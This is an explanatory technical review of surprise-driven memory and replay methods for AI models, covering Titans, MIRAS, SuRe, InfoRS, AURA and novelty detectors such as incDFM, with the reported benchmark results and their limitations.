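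A wrong entry also fades slowly. Each later reading of 2 closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, so it takes 22 correct readings to bring the memory back to within 0.1 of where it started. Momentum makes this worse. With η at 0.5, the first correct reading after the false 12 raises the memory from 3.0 to 3.4, because half of the earlier step carries over (+0.5) and the new reading contributes only −0.1. The forgetting gate doesn't separate good entries from bad ones, because it shrinks everything in the memory by the same proportion.

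Computing gradients one at a time would be slow, so Titans splits the text into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk in parallel, using the memory as it stood at the end of the previous chunk. If 12 appears twice in the same chunk, the second appearance is therefore as surprising as the first, and the memory moves to 4.0 instead of 3.9.

### What Titans achieved

Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of combining the memory with attention. In the version that did best on long texts, the model splits its input into segments and puts related content from memory in front of each one. Attention processes the two together, and its output updates the memory, so attention also influences what the model stores. In another version, the memory runs alongside attention, and in the last, it processes the text before attention does.

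The gains on ordinary language tasks were modest. With 760 million parameters (adjustable weights), a standard transformer averaged 48.6% on eight tests of language and common sense. The strongest rival that mixes attention with a recurrent memory averaged 51.4%, and the Titans memory without attention averaged 51.5%. Of the three versions that combine the Titans memory with attention, two averaged 52.5% and the third 50.9%.

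The differences were much larger in a test in which the model must retrieve a short item hidden in a long distracting text. The table shows accuracy by text length in tokens, on the version that was hardest for the competing models.

| Model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 78.8% | 28.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba2 | 42.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 46.2% | 20.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
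| Titans, memory only | 90.4% | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Titans, memory placed before each segment | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

These results are weak evidence that surprise itself helps. TTT (test-time training) and DeltaNet, two earlier designs, also write in proportion to the memory's error, and both fell to zero. Behrouz and colleagues attribute the advantage over TTT to momentum and forgetting, and their tests of individual components support this. On a long-text task, the memory scored 92.7%, which fell to 87.1% without momentum, 85.6% without forgetting and 85.3% when the memory was linear instead of a deeper network. These tests do not include a version that writes every token equally strongly, so the contribution of surprise itself is unknown.

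On BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through very long documents and asks questions that require combining them, a small Titans model beat both GPT-4 and a Llama model that was about 70 times its size and could search the text. However, the Titans model had been trained on the task, while the other two were general-purpose models, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. In their post for Google, Behrouz and colleagues say the design scales to more than 2 million tokens. All of these tests measure recall within one long input, not whether a model can keep what it learned from one user and apply it correctly months later.

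Independent results are more mixed. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, had to rebuild the design from its description, guessing at several details, because Google had released no code. The memory consistently helped. In a film recommendation task, it raised the average score for ranking the right film from 0.34 to 0.44, although an established recommender without this memory did slightly better, at 0.45. On a standard set of temperature readings, their version beat two competing models but had a higher error than Google had reported (0.487 against 0.420).

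Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory alone could learn from new text. They trained a model on 30% of a collection of news articles, then froze everything except the memory, which kept updating. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly declined after that. One explanation they offer is that the frozen matrices keep producing keys and values suited to the old memory while the memory drifts. They used small models and short chunks, so a larger system might do better. Still, the result suggests that updating a surprise-driven memory alone may not be enough to add knowledge to a finished model.

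### MIRAS and the choice of loss

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), published a few months after Titans, presents MIRAS, a framework that treats Titans as one of a large family of models. A designer makes four choices: the form of the memory, the loss it minimises, the penalty for departing from what it already holds, and the optimisation algorithm. Titans uses a small network, squared error, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights and of changes to them, and gradient descent with momentum. A standard transformer also fits the framework, as a memory that keeps every key and value.

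The framework makes the trade-off between new and old explicit. In the one-number case, with g for the gradient, the simple update gives the same result as choosing the new memory M′ that minimises

g · (M′ − M) + (M′ − M)² / (2θ)

The first term favours fitting the new value, and the second penalises moving away from the old memory. Setting the derivative to zero gives M′ = M − θg, the update used above. Replacing either term produces a different memory.

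Behrouz and colleagues point out that squared error is sensitive to outliers, and one of their three new models, Yaad, addresses this with a Huber loss. For an error e and a threshold δ, scaled to match the example above, it is

loss = e² if |e| ≤ δ, and 2δ|e| − δ² if |e| > δ

Beyond the threshold the gradient stops growing, which caps the step that any one token can cause, such as a single typo in a large document, the example in Google's post. Another of the models, Moneta, instead cubes the size of the error, so the gradient keeps growing with the error. The table shows how far each loss would move the one-number memory from 2, with a step size of 0.05 and δ = 1.

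| Loss | Move when 2.1 arrives | Move when 12 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Titans) | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Huber loss (Yaad) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Cubed error (Moneta) | 0.0015 | 15 |

The real Moneta rescales its memory and learns its step sizes, so it wouldn't overshoot the target like this, but the table shows how much more weight it gives to extreme values. Behrouz and colleagues report that all three new models beat transformers and earlier recurrent designs on language modelling, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. Moneta did slightly worse than the other two, which is consistent with outliers being mostly unhelpful. But the models also differ in how they retain old content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

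A cap limits the damage from a false reading of 12, but it also slows learning when the reading is true. If the quantity really has changed to 12, the memory gets within 1 of the new value after 22 readings with squared error and after 90 with the Huber loss. Yaad can adjust δ to the context, so it may learn where large errors tend to be noise, but it has only the text to judge from.

### The retraction of SR-TTT

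Giving surprising items priority can also leave out important ones. The evidence comes from SR-TTT, a design related to Titans that adds a surprise-based store to a TTT model. Each layer measures its memory's error in reconstructing a token and compares that error with a running threshold, set at about the 95th percentile. Tokens with errors above the threshold go into a small cache, which stores them exactly so the model can consult them later.

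The first version of the paper reported that the cache raised exact recall of a hidden item by 23 percentage points. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) withdrew that claim. The code had read the model's predictions one position too late, when the answer was already in the input, so the models had only learned to copy it. Swamynathan confirmed this by training a model on texts that did not contain the answer before the point where the model had to give it. The model still reached 100% accuracy on the faulty measure within 100 training steps. The cache also gave the model access to later tokens, including the answer.

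With these errors fixed, Swamynathan tested a plain TTT model and two versions with the cache, using eight-digit codes hidden at five depths in texts of three lengths. No model recalled a code exactly in any of the 2,250 trials. Because the plain model also failed every time, this result alone can't show what went wrong, so Swamynathan measured the steps separately.

The first problem was that the cache rarely stored codes that appeared early. When the code sat a tenth of the way into the text, only 0 to 1% of its digits were in the cache by the time the model needed them, compared with 49 to 66% when it sat in the middle of the two longer texts. At the start of a text the memory hasn't adapted to anything, so it reconstructs every token badly. A code there is no more surprising than the ordinary words around it and doesn't pass a threshold set by the most surprising few per cent. An unusual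 item stands out only after the memory has learned to handle routine text. Early items also most need a long-term memory, because the delay before the model uses them is longest.

The second problem was retrieval, which had little to do with surprise. When Swamynathan forced the whole code into the cache, exact recall was still zero. At the length they had trained on, the models got about 17% of individual digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. The cache matched entries by content without recording their order, and eight stored digits look much alike. The storage failure, rather than the retrieval failure, therefore counts against surprise as a rule for what to keep.

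This evidence is limited. The models had 15.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Swamynathan trained them with one random seed and one kind of hidden item. The experiment also didn't test Titans. Swamynathan argues that the bias may extend to Titans because surprise grows with reconstruction error in both designs. But SR-TTT stores only what exceeds a relative threshold, whereas Titans writes more strongly when the error is larger. Titans would presumably write almost everything strongly at the start of a text, and later writes could then overwrite the early ones. Its high scores in the retrieval test suggest that this is not a severe problem at 16,000 tokens. Breaking those scores down by the position of the hidden item would check this directly.

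### Surprising or recent

Recency is another criterion for choosing what to keep in memory. The world models described earlier, which predict what an agent will observe next, also need to remember what has dropped out of view. In *On Memory*, Laird and Clark (2025) compared four kinds of memory in a simulated maze with random wall colours and objects. The first kept the last ten frames unchanged, the second used the recurrent model Mamba, and the third was based on Titans. The fourth, mLSTM, stored keys and values in a matrix whose old contents fade by a learned factor at each step. They connected each memory to the world model in five ways and asked it to predict 10, 20 or 50 frames ahead without seeing any of those frames.

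The table shows the best result among the five connections. Higher image similarity is better, as is lower internal error, which measures mistakes in the model's compressed representation of the scene.

| Memory | Similarity, 10 frames | Internal error, 10 frames | Similarity, 50 frames | Internal error, 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.703 | 1.09 | 0.539 | 1.36 |
| Last ten frames | 0.736 | 0.91 | 0.529 | 1.35 |
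| Mamba | 0.709 | 1.03 | 0.583 | 1.35 |
| Titans | 0.710 | 0.96 | 0.568 | 1.21 |
| mLSTM | 0.783 | 0.89 | 0.584 | 1.30 |

Reporting only the best of the five connections makes every memory look better than it is. Across all five connections and three measures of image quality, the Titans memory did worse than no memory in 11 of 15 comparisons at 10 frames, where mLSTM was clearly ahead. At 50 frames the Titans memory had the lowest internal error, but its lead is within the variation between the three training runs.

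Laird and Clark suggest that surprise is the wrong criterion for predicting the next frame, which depends mostly on the last few. In mLSTM, an item's weight falls steadily with age, whereas in their Titans memory an oddly coloured wall seen long ago can leave a lasting trace at the expense of the corridor the agent has just entered. That would also fit the better result at 50 frames, where distant landmarks may matter more. Their second explanation is that a memory that learns by gradient steps is harder to train inside a larger model, and that their training method cut some of the calculation short.

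The version described in the study is also simpler than Google's. Its update has a learned step size but no momentum or separate forgetting term, two of the components that mattered most in Google's tests. A forgetting term would add some of the missing emphasis on recent tokens. With α at 0.01, for example, the direct contribution of a token from 100 steps earlier shrinks to 37% of its original size. The study is therefore better evidence about purely surprise-based writing than about the full Titans design, and it covers only one environment.

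### Writing what changes the next action

A different approach is to store whatever would help the system act. Chen (2026), in *AURA*, proposes this for robots, which may run for a very long time on hardware with little memory. The AURA memory is a matrix W of fixed size, and a gate g, either 0 or 1, decides at each step whether to update it:

Wₜ = gₜ · (updated W) + (1 − gₜ) · Wₜ₋₁

When g is 0, the memory doesn't change. A small network computes g from the current observation, the last thing read from memory, and the memory's reconstruction error, which measures surprise. But the gate learns from errors in the robot's predicted actions, with a penalty if it writes on more than a target share of steps (15% by default). A surprising observation that is irrelevant to the next action should therefore leave the gate closed.

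Chen tested this mainly on artificial recall tasks, in which a model has to remember several changing pairs of symbols in a stream full of distractions. With the largest memory, AURA answered every question correctly with about 2.2 writes per second, compared with 20 for a model that wrote at every step. Models that wrote about three times a second, at random or at regular intervals, got 37% right, so the gate's choice of steps mattered. With smaller memories, AURA still wrote five to seven times less often than the model that wrote at every step, but it answered 90 to 96% of questions correctly, while that model still answered all of them.

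It is still unclear whether action error is a better guide than surprise. Chen trained a gate on reconstruction error for comparison, but it collapsed and wrote almost nothing to memory, so it wasn't a useful comparison. In a test with a simulated robot, the robot succeeded in 14 of 60 attempts with AURA, 14 without any added memory, and 13 with a memory that wrote at every step. The gate did no visible harm in this test, but the results don't show that the memory helped either.

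AURA's training also depends on knowing the right action. In the recall tasks it came from the answer key, and in the robot test it came from 15 earlier attempts, out of 150, in which the robot had succeeded without added memory. The university assistant has no such reference when a student reports a new thesis deadline. The new date would change the assistant's next answer just as much if it were false as if it were true, so a gate of this kind would tend to store it either way.

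## SuRe and the choice of which examples to rehearse

Titans and AURA write to a memory separate from the rest of the model. To put new knowledge in the model's own weights, a developer usually trains the model on one task after another, and each task can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, in which the system stores some earlier examples in a buffer and mixes them into later training. The buffer is small, so the developer needs a rule for choosing which examples to store.

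Replay methods usually choose at random which examples to keep. In reservoir sampling, once the buffer holds its maximum of M examples, the Nth example in the stream has an M/N chance of replacing a random one, so every example so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. Surprise-prioritised Replay (SuRe), which Hazard and colleagues proposed in November 2025, keeps the most surprising examples instead.

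### How SuRe works

When the data for a new task arrive, SuRe runs the current model over them and computes each sequence's average surprise per token, counting both the input text and the answer. It stores the sequences with the highest scores in a buffer that holds 2% of the data, with an equal quota for each task. The model then trains on all of the new task's examples and rehearses one stored example for every two new ones. Surprise therefore affects only which examples the model sees again.

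Hazard and colleagues leave the original model fixed and train adapters, small sets of added weights (the common kind is called LoRA). SuRe has two. The fast adapter trains in the normal way, and after each step the slow adapter moves a little towards it:

slow ← β · slow + (1 − β) · fast

With β at 0.995, the slow adapter moves 0.5% of the way toward the fast adapter at each step, so it roughly averages the fast adapter over the last 200 steps. A few odd examples can change the fast adapter a lot but barely change the average. With β at 0.999, the average covers about 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 58.1%, presumably because the slow adapter changed too slowly to learn the new tasks.

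The two parts of the design address two causes of forgetting. Better selection reduces what Hazard and colleagues call selection error, which occurs when the buffer represents the past badly, so rehearsing it preserves the wrong things. Averaging reduces integration error, which occurs because each training step uses only a few examples and the resulting noise damages what the model already knew. Neither part can fix the error that the other addresses. Hazard and colleagues also prove an upper limit on forgetting, which is the sum of the two errors and a term for how much the tasks differ.

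The proof doesn't show that selecting examples by surprise is best. It defines selection error as how far the average loss on the buffer can be from the average loss on all past data. A random sample matches that average except for chance variation, whereas the most surprising examples have unusually high loss when they are selected. Hazard and colleagues acknowledge that a general proof for surprise would need further assumptions. They justify selecting by surprise with their experiments and the argument that high-loss examples carry more of the training signal.

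### Results on two benchmarks

Most of the experiments used T5-Large, an older language model, on a standard benchmark with few tasks and on another called Large Number of Tasks. The table shows the average accuracy over all tasks after the model trained on the last one. Joint training, in which the model trains on all the tasks at once, is the usual estimate of the best achievable result.

| Training method | Standard benchmark | Large Number of Tasks |
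|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| Random replay | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| Surprise replay | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Random replay, slow adapter | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| Surprise replay, slow adapter | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Joint training | 80.0% | 76.3% |

Replay of any kind made by far the largest difference. With many tasks, surprise-based selection added 3.0 points to random replay, the slow adapter added 3.4, and the two together added 6.0, which fits the idea that they correct separate errors. On the standard benchmark, surprise-based selection added only 0.3 points.

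A smaller test with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, showed a much larger gap between random and surprise replay. With many tasks, random replay reached 50.5% and surprise replay 68.5%, close to the 69.1% of joint training. The slow adapter slightly lowered both replay scores. Hazard and colleagues call these results preliminary because they had the computing power for only one task order per benchmark.

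### How much of the gain comes from surprise

Random replay in the table above uses reservoir sampling, which doesn't take surprise into account. Unlike SuRe, it also ignores where one task ends and the next begins, so it gives no task a guaranteed share of the buffer. Hazard and colleagues therefore also compared a random buffer with equal quotas to a surprise buffer, filling both at the end of each task. The next table shows the results on the Large Number of Tasks benchmark, with one stored example for every four new ones.

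| Examples in buffer | Random | Surprise | Random, slow adapter | Surprise, slow adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71.5% | 71.4% | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| 300 | 72.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| 500 | 72.4% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| 1,500 | 73.0% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |

Reservoir sampling scored between 69.1% and 70.7% at these sizes. Using equal quotas and filling the buffer later improved random replay by 1.7 to 3.3 points, and choosing examples by surprise then changed the score by −0.2 to +1.5 points. Most of SuRe's advantage over ordinary random replay seems to come from a balanced buffer.

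At the smallest buffer size, choosing by surprise was no better than choosing at random in this comparison, although a version that fills the buffer before training on each task reached 72.3%. A very small buffer of unusual examples probably leaves out too much of each task. Pandia and colleagues likewise found that choosing by perplexity within clusters hurt accuracy when they kept little of the data. With 300 stored examples, surprise's lead over the balanced random buffer grew as rehearsal became rarer, from 0.9 points at one replayed example for every two new ones to 1.7 points at one for every sixteen.

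SuRe's accuracy depends more on which tokens it scores than on any of this. When Hazard and colleagues computed surprise on the answer alone, accuracy fell to 61.2% with many tasks and 64.9% on the standard benchmark, far below random replay. The answers in these tasks are labels of one or a few words. Ranking examples by the surprise of their labels probably fills the buffer with the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability, while other labels may never get in. Scoring the whole sequence avoids this, but most of the tokens are then input, so the score largely reflects how unusual the input text is.

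The benefit also disappeared when there were no labels. In a test of continued pretraining, the model learned to predict text from five academic subjects in turn. Its final average perplexity was 15.66 with random replay and 15.72 with surprise replay. Surprise replay with the slow adapter reached 11.63, better than joint training, but Hazard and colleagues don't report random replay with the slow adapter for this test, so we can't tell whether surprise contributed. The experiment is small, but it is closer than the labelled tasks to a system that learns from ordinary text.

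Other recent comparisons also find modest effects. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) describes an image classifier that learned 1,000 classes in stages. Replaying everything preserved 83.7% accuracy, while storing only the surprising examples preserved 84.2% with half the storage, a difference within chance variation. Selecting by surprise therefore saved space without improving accuracy. *SPRInG* (2026) adapts a language model to individual users' writing and keeps the examples that score highest on a measure of how far the user's writing has drifted. On one task, the model's output overlapped with the user's real text slightly more with this method than when examples were kept at random (0.351 against 0.335), and the paper concludes that the exact rule for keeping examples matters little.

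### Earlier studies in which surprise did badly

Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained a simulated car to handle five kinds of road junction in turn, with 10,000 experiences of each. The car had a small buffer of recent experiences and a long-term buffer, which they filled in one of four ways: with the most surprising experiences, the most rewarding ones, a random sample, or a set spread as widely as possible over the situations the car had met. The car forgot earlier junctions when the long-term buffer held the most surprising or most rewarding experiences, but not when it held the random sample or the widely spread set.

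Their explanation is that surprise marks what a system has not learned. Surprising examples help it learn something new, but a buffer has to preserve what the system already does well, and the examples it gets wrong represent that poorly. Keeping the experiences with the smallest errors also gave poor results in their exploratory tests, so the buffer seems to need both typical and unusual examples.

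Surprise did fairly well in another of their tests, in which a classifier learned handwritten digits two at a time. This may be partly because each digit has a fixed label to compare predictions with. For the car, surprise was the gap between the network's estimate of future reward and a corrected estimate that also depended on the network, so a large gap could mean that the network's estimates were still poor rather than that the experience was unusual.

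The same problem appeared with language models. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT to classify five sets of texts, such as news stories and product reviews, and compared seven ways of filling a buffer with a tenth of the data. Reservoir sampling averaged 71.0% accuracy, choosing by highest loss 63.7%, and choosing by surprise 60.9%. On question answering, surprise and reservoir sampling tied at 58.0. Araujo and colleagues think the question-answering tasks were more alike, which would make the choice of examples less important.

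The surprise and high-loss buffers held mostly examples from the most recent tasks and few from the early ones. When the buffer could hold half of the data or more, all seven methods did about equally well. But this imbalance was only part of the problem, because both buffers held many examples from one task, a set of questions posted on Yahoo, and the model still forgot much of it. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the stored examples were not typical of that task.

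SuRe differs from these methods in two ways, and its ablations (tests that change one part of a design at a time) show that both are important. Its quotas prevent recent tasks from crowding out old ones. Without quotas, a buffer ranks scores from different versions of the model, which aren't really comparable. SuRe also scores whole sequences rather than just labels. The highest-loss method in Araujo and colleagues' study scored labels and fell 7.3 points short of reservoir sampling. SuRe's label-only version fell 7.9 points short on the larger benchmark even with quotas, so quotas alone don't make up for a poor score.

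Araujo and colleagues also defined "surprise" differently. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is how unsure the model is before it sees the answer, and looked for jumps from one batch to the next. An unsure model can still give the correct label a fairly high probability, and a confident model can give it a very low one. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against surprisal than the shared name suggests, and the high-loss result is the closer comparison.

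### InfoRS and the test for outliers

Surprising examples include outliers that don't fit anything else. Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, add a second score to exclude them. For a candidate with input x and label y, and a buffer of stored examples B, the scores are

surprise = −log p(y | x, B)

learnability = log p(y again | x, B, y)

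The surprise here comes from a model that knows only the buffer. Learnability measures how likely the model would find the same label if it met the example again after adding it. The total is

score = surprise + η · learnability

where η sets the weight of the second part. Learnability is usually negative, so it acts as a penalty. Suppose two candidates both have a surprise of 4.0 nats. After the update, the model gives one label a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.03. With η = 1, the first scores 4.0 − 0.7 = 3.3 and the second 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5. Sun and colleagues show that with η = 1 the score is never lower than the example's Bayesian surprise.

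Updating a whole neural network exactly would take far too much computation. Sun and colleagues instead put a simple linear model on top of the features the network extracts from each image. They can directly calculate the effect of adding one example to this model, and the scoring takes little extra time.

The calculation resembles RHO-LOSS, which also subtracts a second model's loss from the current model's. But the second model in RHO-LOSS has not been trained on the candidate, while here it has. Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect by fitting a curve to ten stored points. A new point far from the curve but in the middle of the stored points has low learnability, because its neighbours outweigh it. An equally surprising point outside their range has high learnability, because no stored points nearby conflict with it.

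For the university assistant, a true change to the thesis deadline would therefore look like an outlier beside the many stored examples of the old date. The buffer has nothing about a new scholarship, so a false statement about one would be easy to absorb and would score high.

Sun and colleagues first used the score greedily, replacing the least informative stored example whenever a more informative one arrived. At the start of a new task everything is surprising, so this method discarded old examples just when the model needed to rehearse them. In their final method, InfoRS, only examples that score above a moving threshold enter an ordinary reservoir draw, which randomly selects what to store. InfoRS does not need to be told when a new task begins. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the ten classes arrive two at a time, the buffer holds 200 images, and one pair of classes may get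 10 or 30 times as much training as the others.

| Way of filling the buffer | Equal training | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 50.3% | 40.6% | 32.9% |
| Greedy use of the score | 45.0% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| InfoRS | 52.6% | 46.7% | 42.1% |
| Separate reservoir for each class | 48.4% | 47.7% | 48.9% |

InfoRS did best with equal training, and its accuracy fell much less than reservoir sampling's as the imbalance grew. Keeping a separate reservoir for each class, which uses no surprise score, did better than InfoRS in the two unequal cases. That method works only when the imbalance is between classes, so InfoRS is more general. Setting η to zero, which leaves only the surprise score, lowered accuracy, and so did setting it very high.

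### Wrong labels and missing task boundaries

Hazard and colleagues tested SuRe on curated benchmarks, whose answers are supposed to be correct, and never gave it false input. A buffer that ranks examples by how surprising their labels are would collect mislabelled examples, much as high-loss selection did for image classifiers, and the model would rehearse them repeatedly.

SuRe's averaging over the whole sequence would partly protect it here, because one wrong label barely raises the average. But averaging would offer little protection against a short false statement, because the false words make up much of the sequence.

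*Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) points out that when labels may be wrong, a rise in an example's loss is ambiguous. The model may be forgetting a correct label or unlearning a wrong one, and in the second case rehearsal makes the model worse. The paper's method also takes similar examples into account, and it improved three existing replay methods when many labels were wrong. In *CARES*, Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026) replace the learner's loss with a separate, fixed model that places examples by similarity. They then choose a set that covers each class, giving more weight to dense regions. Their method ranked among the best on balanced, imbalanced and mislabelled data, and under imbalance it outperformed the strongest competing method by up to 7.6 points. Both approaches rely on errors being scattered, so a falsehood that many users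 repeat would presumably be treated as a typical example.

SuRe's results therefore don't support using surprise to decide what a model should learn in the first place. A simplified version of SuRe that Metales and Grabenheinrich trained only on surprising claims learned most of the lies in its stream.

SuRe also needs to be told where each task begins and ends, because its quotas depend on it. An assistant that learns from students' chats would receive questions about fees, exams and thesis deadlines in no fixed order. Hazard and colleagues expect early tasks would dominate the buffer if they simply dropped the boundaries. They suggest detecting shifts in the data or rebalancing the buffer during training, but have not yet tested either.

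## Novelty detectors that decide when to learn a new concept

SuRe relies on someone to announce each new task, and in most continual-learning experiments, researchers similarly tell the model which data are new. A deployed system has to work this out itself. One approach is to add a novelty detector, a separate component that checks whether an input matches anything the system already knows. If it doesn't, the system stores the input as something new or asks a person what it is.

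### Measuring the fit to known classes

Most of these detectors use a frozen network, which has already been trained and no longer changes. The network turns each image, sound or sentence into a list of numbers, called features, and gives similar inputs similar features. The detector then measures how far an input's features are from those of each known class.

One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance between the features z and the centre μ of a class:

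d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The matrix Σ describes how much features vary within a class, so a deviation adds less to the distance in directions where the class varies more. If a class has a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input with a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

Another measure is reconstruction error. For each class, the detector finds the few directions in which the features vary most. It describes a new input using only those directions, rebuilds the features from that description and measures how far they are from the originals. Suppose the features of one class vary only along the horizontal axis of a plane. An input at (3, 0.2) is rebuilt as (3, 0), an error of 0.2, while one at (3, 4) has an error of 4. The detector treats an input as novel if the error is above a threshold for every known class. This measure can miss novel inputs that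 lie far from every member of a class but along the same directions. For example, an input at (100, 0.2) also has an error of only 0.2.

Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, built an image classifier around the Mahalanobis distance. When an image is far from every class it has learned, the system asks for its name and moves the centre of the named class:

μ ← (n · μ + z) / (n + 1)

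Here n is the number of examples of the class so far. The network never changes, so learning one class can't overwrite another. Final accuracy averaged 87.9% on three data sets with half the classes held back until after deployment, compared with 89.6% for a network fine-tuned on everything at once. The detector was less reliable, with an average F-score of 79%. The F-score combines precision and recall, and Kaymak and colleagues had set the threshold to make those two similar. That implies roughly a fifth of the detector's queries were unnecessary and that it missed about a fifth of the images it should have queried.

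### incDFM and error propagation

A wrong novelty decision does more damage when the system learns from it. Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CONCLAD*, describe this as error propagation, where detection mistakes lead to wrong parameters in the next update, which make later detection worse. Suppose a classifier has been trained on cats and dogs, and foxes start to appear. The detector flags the foxes along with some unusual dogs, and the system trains on all of them as one new class. It now mistakes more dogs for foxes. When wolves appear, they may fit this mixed class well enough that the detector treats them as familiar, and the system never creates a class for them.

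The same group, mostly at Intel, had tried to limit this problem two years earlier. Rios, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *incDFM*, gave their detector batches of unlabelled images that mixed known classes with one new class. A low threshold would let in many familiar images, and a high one would leave too few novel images to describe the new class. incDFM therefore starts with only the images that fit the known classes worst and builds a rough model of the new class from them. It then ranks the remaining images by a ratio:

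score = error under the best-fitting known class / error under the new class

An image with errors of 6 and 2 scores 3, so it probably belongs to the new class. An image with errors of 6 and 6 scores only 1, because it fits neither the old classes nor the new one. incDFM adds the highest-scoring images to the new class, rebuilds its model of that class and repeats the process.

Rios and colleagues measured error propagation by letting each detector update itself on its own detections, then repeating the test with the true labels. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one.

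| Detector | CIFAR-10, own detections | CIFAR-10, true labels | CIFAR-100, own detections | CIFAR-100, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| Reconstruction error, single threshold | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.638 | 0.652 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.586 | 0.588 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.666 | 0.738 | 0.457 | 0.672 |

On CIFAR-100, learning from its own mistakes took the confidence-based detector from mediocre to worse than guessing. incDFM lost almost nothing.

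These tests were easier than a real stream in two ways. incDFM could rely on each batch holding exactly one new class, and it performs poorly when several arrive together because it lumps them into one. In a real stream, familiar inputs also usually far outnumber novel ones. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are novel, a detector that catches 90% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would flag 90 novel inputs and 495 familiar ones. When Rios and colleagues made familiar images four times as common as novel ones, incDFM's score on a measure that accounts for false alarms fell only from 98.2 to 95.0, while the single-threshold version's score fell from 72.1 to 44.2.

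### Which inputs to ask about

Two later systems, COUQ (Rios, Sydir and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning*) and CUAL (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024, *CUAL*), handle several new classes at once and can ask a person a few questions. Both calculate incDFM's ratio for each provisional new class. If the ratio is high, the system labels the input itself (pseudo-labelling). If it is low, the system treats the input as familiar and doesn't need to learn from it. Inputs in between are ambiguous and the most worth asking a person about. In many of the tests, the system could ask about only 1.25% of the incoming data.

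COUQ asks a person about some ambiguous inputs and some clearly novel ones, and its AUC averaged 0.882 across five data sets. Asking about random inputs gave 0.863, and asking only about the most novel gave 0.833. The most novel inputs probably did worse than random ones because the system can already label the clearest cases correctly, so a person's answer adds little. Selecting the training text with the highest perplexity also often did worse than selecting at random.

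Pseudo-labels can help or hurt, depending on how the system picks them. The table shows classification accuracy averaged over all tasks. The last two rows show results for a simpler method that requests labels for images the classifier is unsure about.

| Method | ImageNet-21K subset | Places | EuroSAT | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAL | 86.6% | 53.0% | 95.8% | 65.0% |
| CUAL without pseudo-labels, 8 times the questions | 83.6% | 50.3% | 88.3% | 61.3% |
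| Simpler method, questions only | 76.1% | 41.7% | 91.0% | 56.2% |
| Simpler method with pseudo-labels | 61.7% | 34.7% | 83.6% | 46.9% |

CUAL's pseudo-labels improved accuracy more than did eight times as many answers from a person. When they were instead selected using the classifier's own confidence, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points.

### Answering, hedging or asking

The detectors so far sort images. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, the June 2026 paper by Louis Mouchon whose image classifier saved storage by keeping only surprising examples, also describes a conversational system. A frozen network compares each input with a memory of things users have taught the system, and the result controls how a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) responds. In outline, the score is

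score = 1 − (s − μ) / σ

where s is the similarity to the closest item in memory, and μ and σ are the average and spread of similarities between unrelated things. An input no closer to memory than unrelated things are to each other scores 1. Mouchon calls this surprise, but it is a novelty score because it involves no prediction.

| Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Answers confidently from the stored fact |
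| 0.35 to 0.65 | Suggests an answer and says it is unsure |
| Above 0.65 | Describes what it perceives, says the concept is new and asks the user to explain it |

The adjustment for unrelated things matters because the network gives even unrelated pairs a similarity of about 0.72. Before Mouchon added it, a new image scored 0.39, which put it in the middle band, and the model started making things up. Afterwards, known concepts scored about 0.14 and new ones about 1.0.

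Mouchon put the decision in a separate detector because language models are unreliable at identifying which concepts they have learned. In each of eight trials, the system learned 15 concepts, and three methods then had to tell these from 15 it had never been taught. The external detector had an AUC of 0.966. The model's own confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, had an AUC of 0.618, and the probability it assigned to answering "yes, I know" had an AUC of 0.292. An AUC of 0.292 means that the model usually assigned a higher probability to the untaught concepts. Mouchon's explanation is that the model claims to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones, but equal confidence would give an AUC of 0.5.

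The comparison favours the detector because "known" here means taught to the system, which the detector can check directly against its memory. The pool also included people and places, so the model may have known some of the untaught concepts from its original training. The 0.966 comes from a text-matching network, while a different network produces the score that selects the three behaviours. The result therefore shows that the detector can recognise what is in its memory, but not whether 0.35 and 0.65 are good thresholds.

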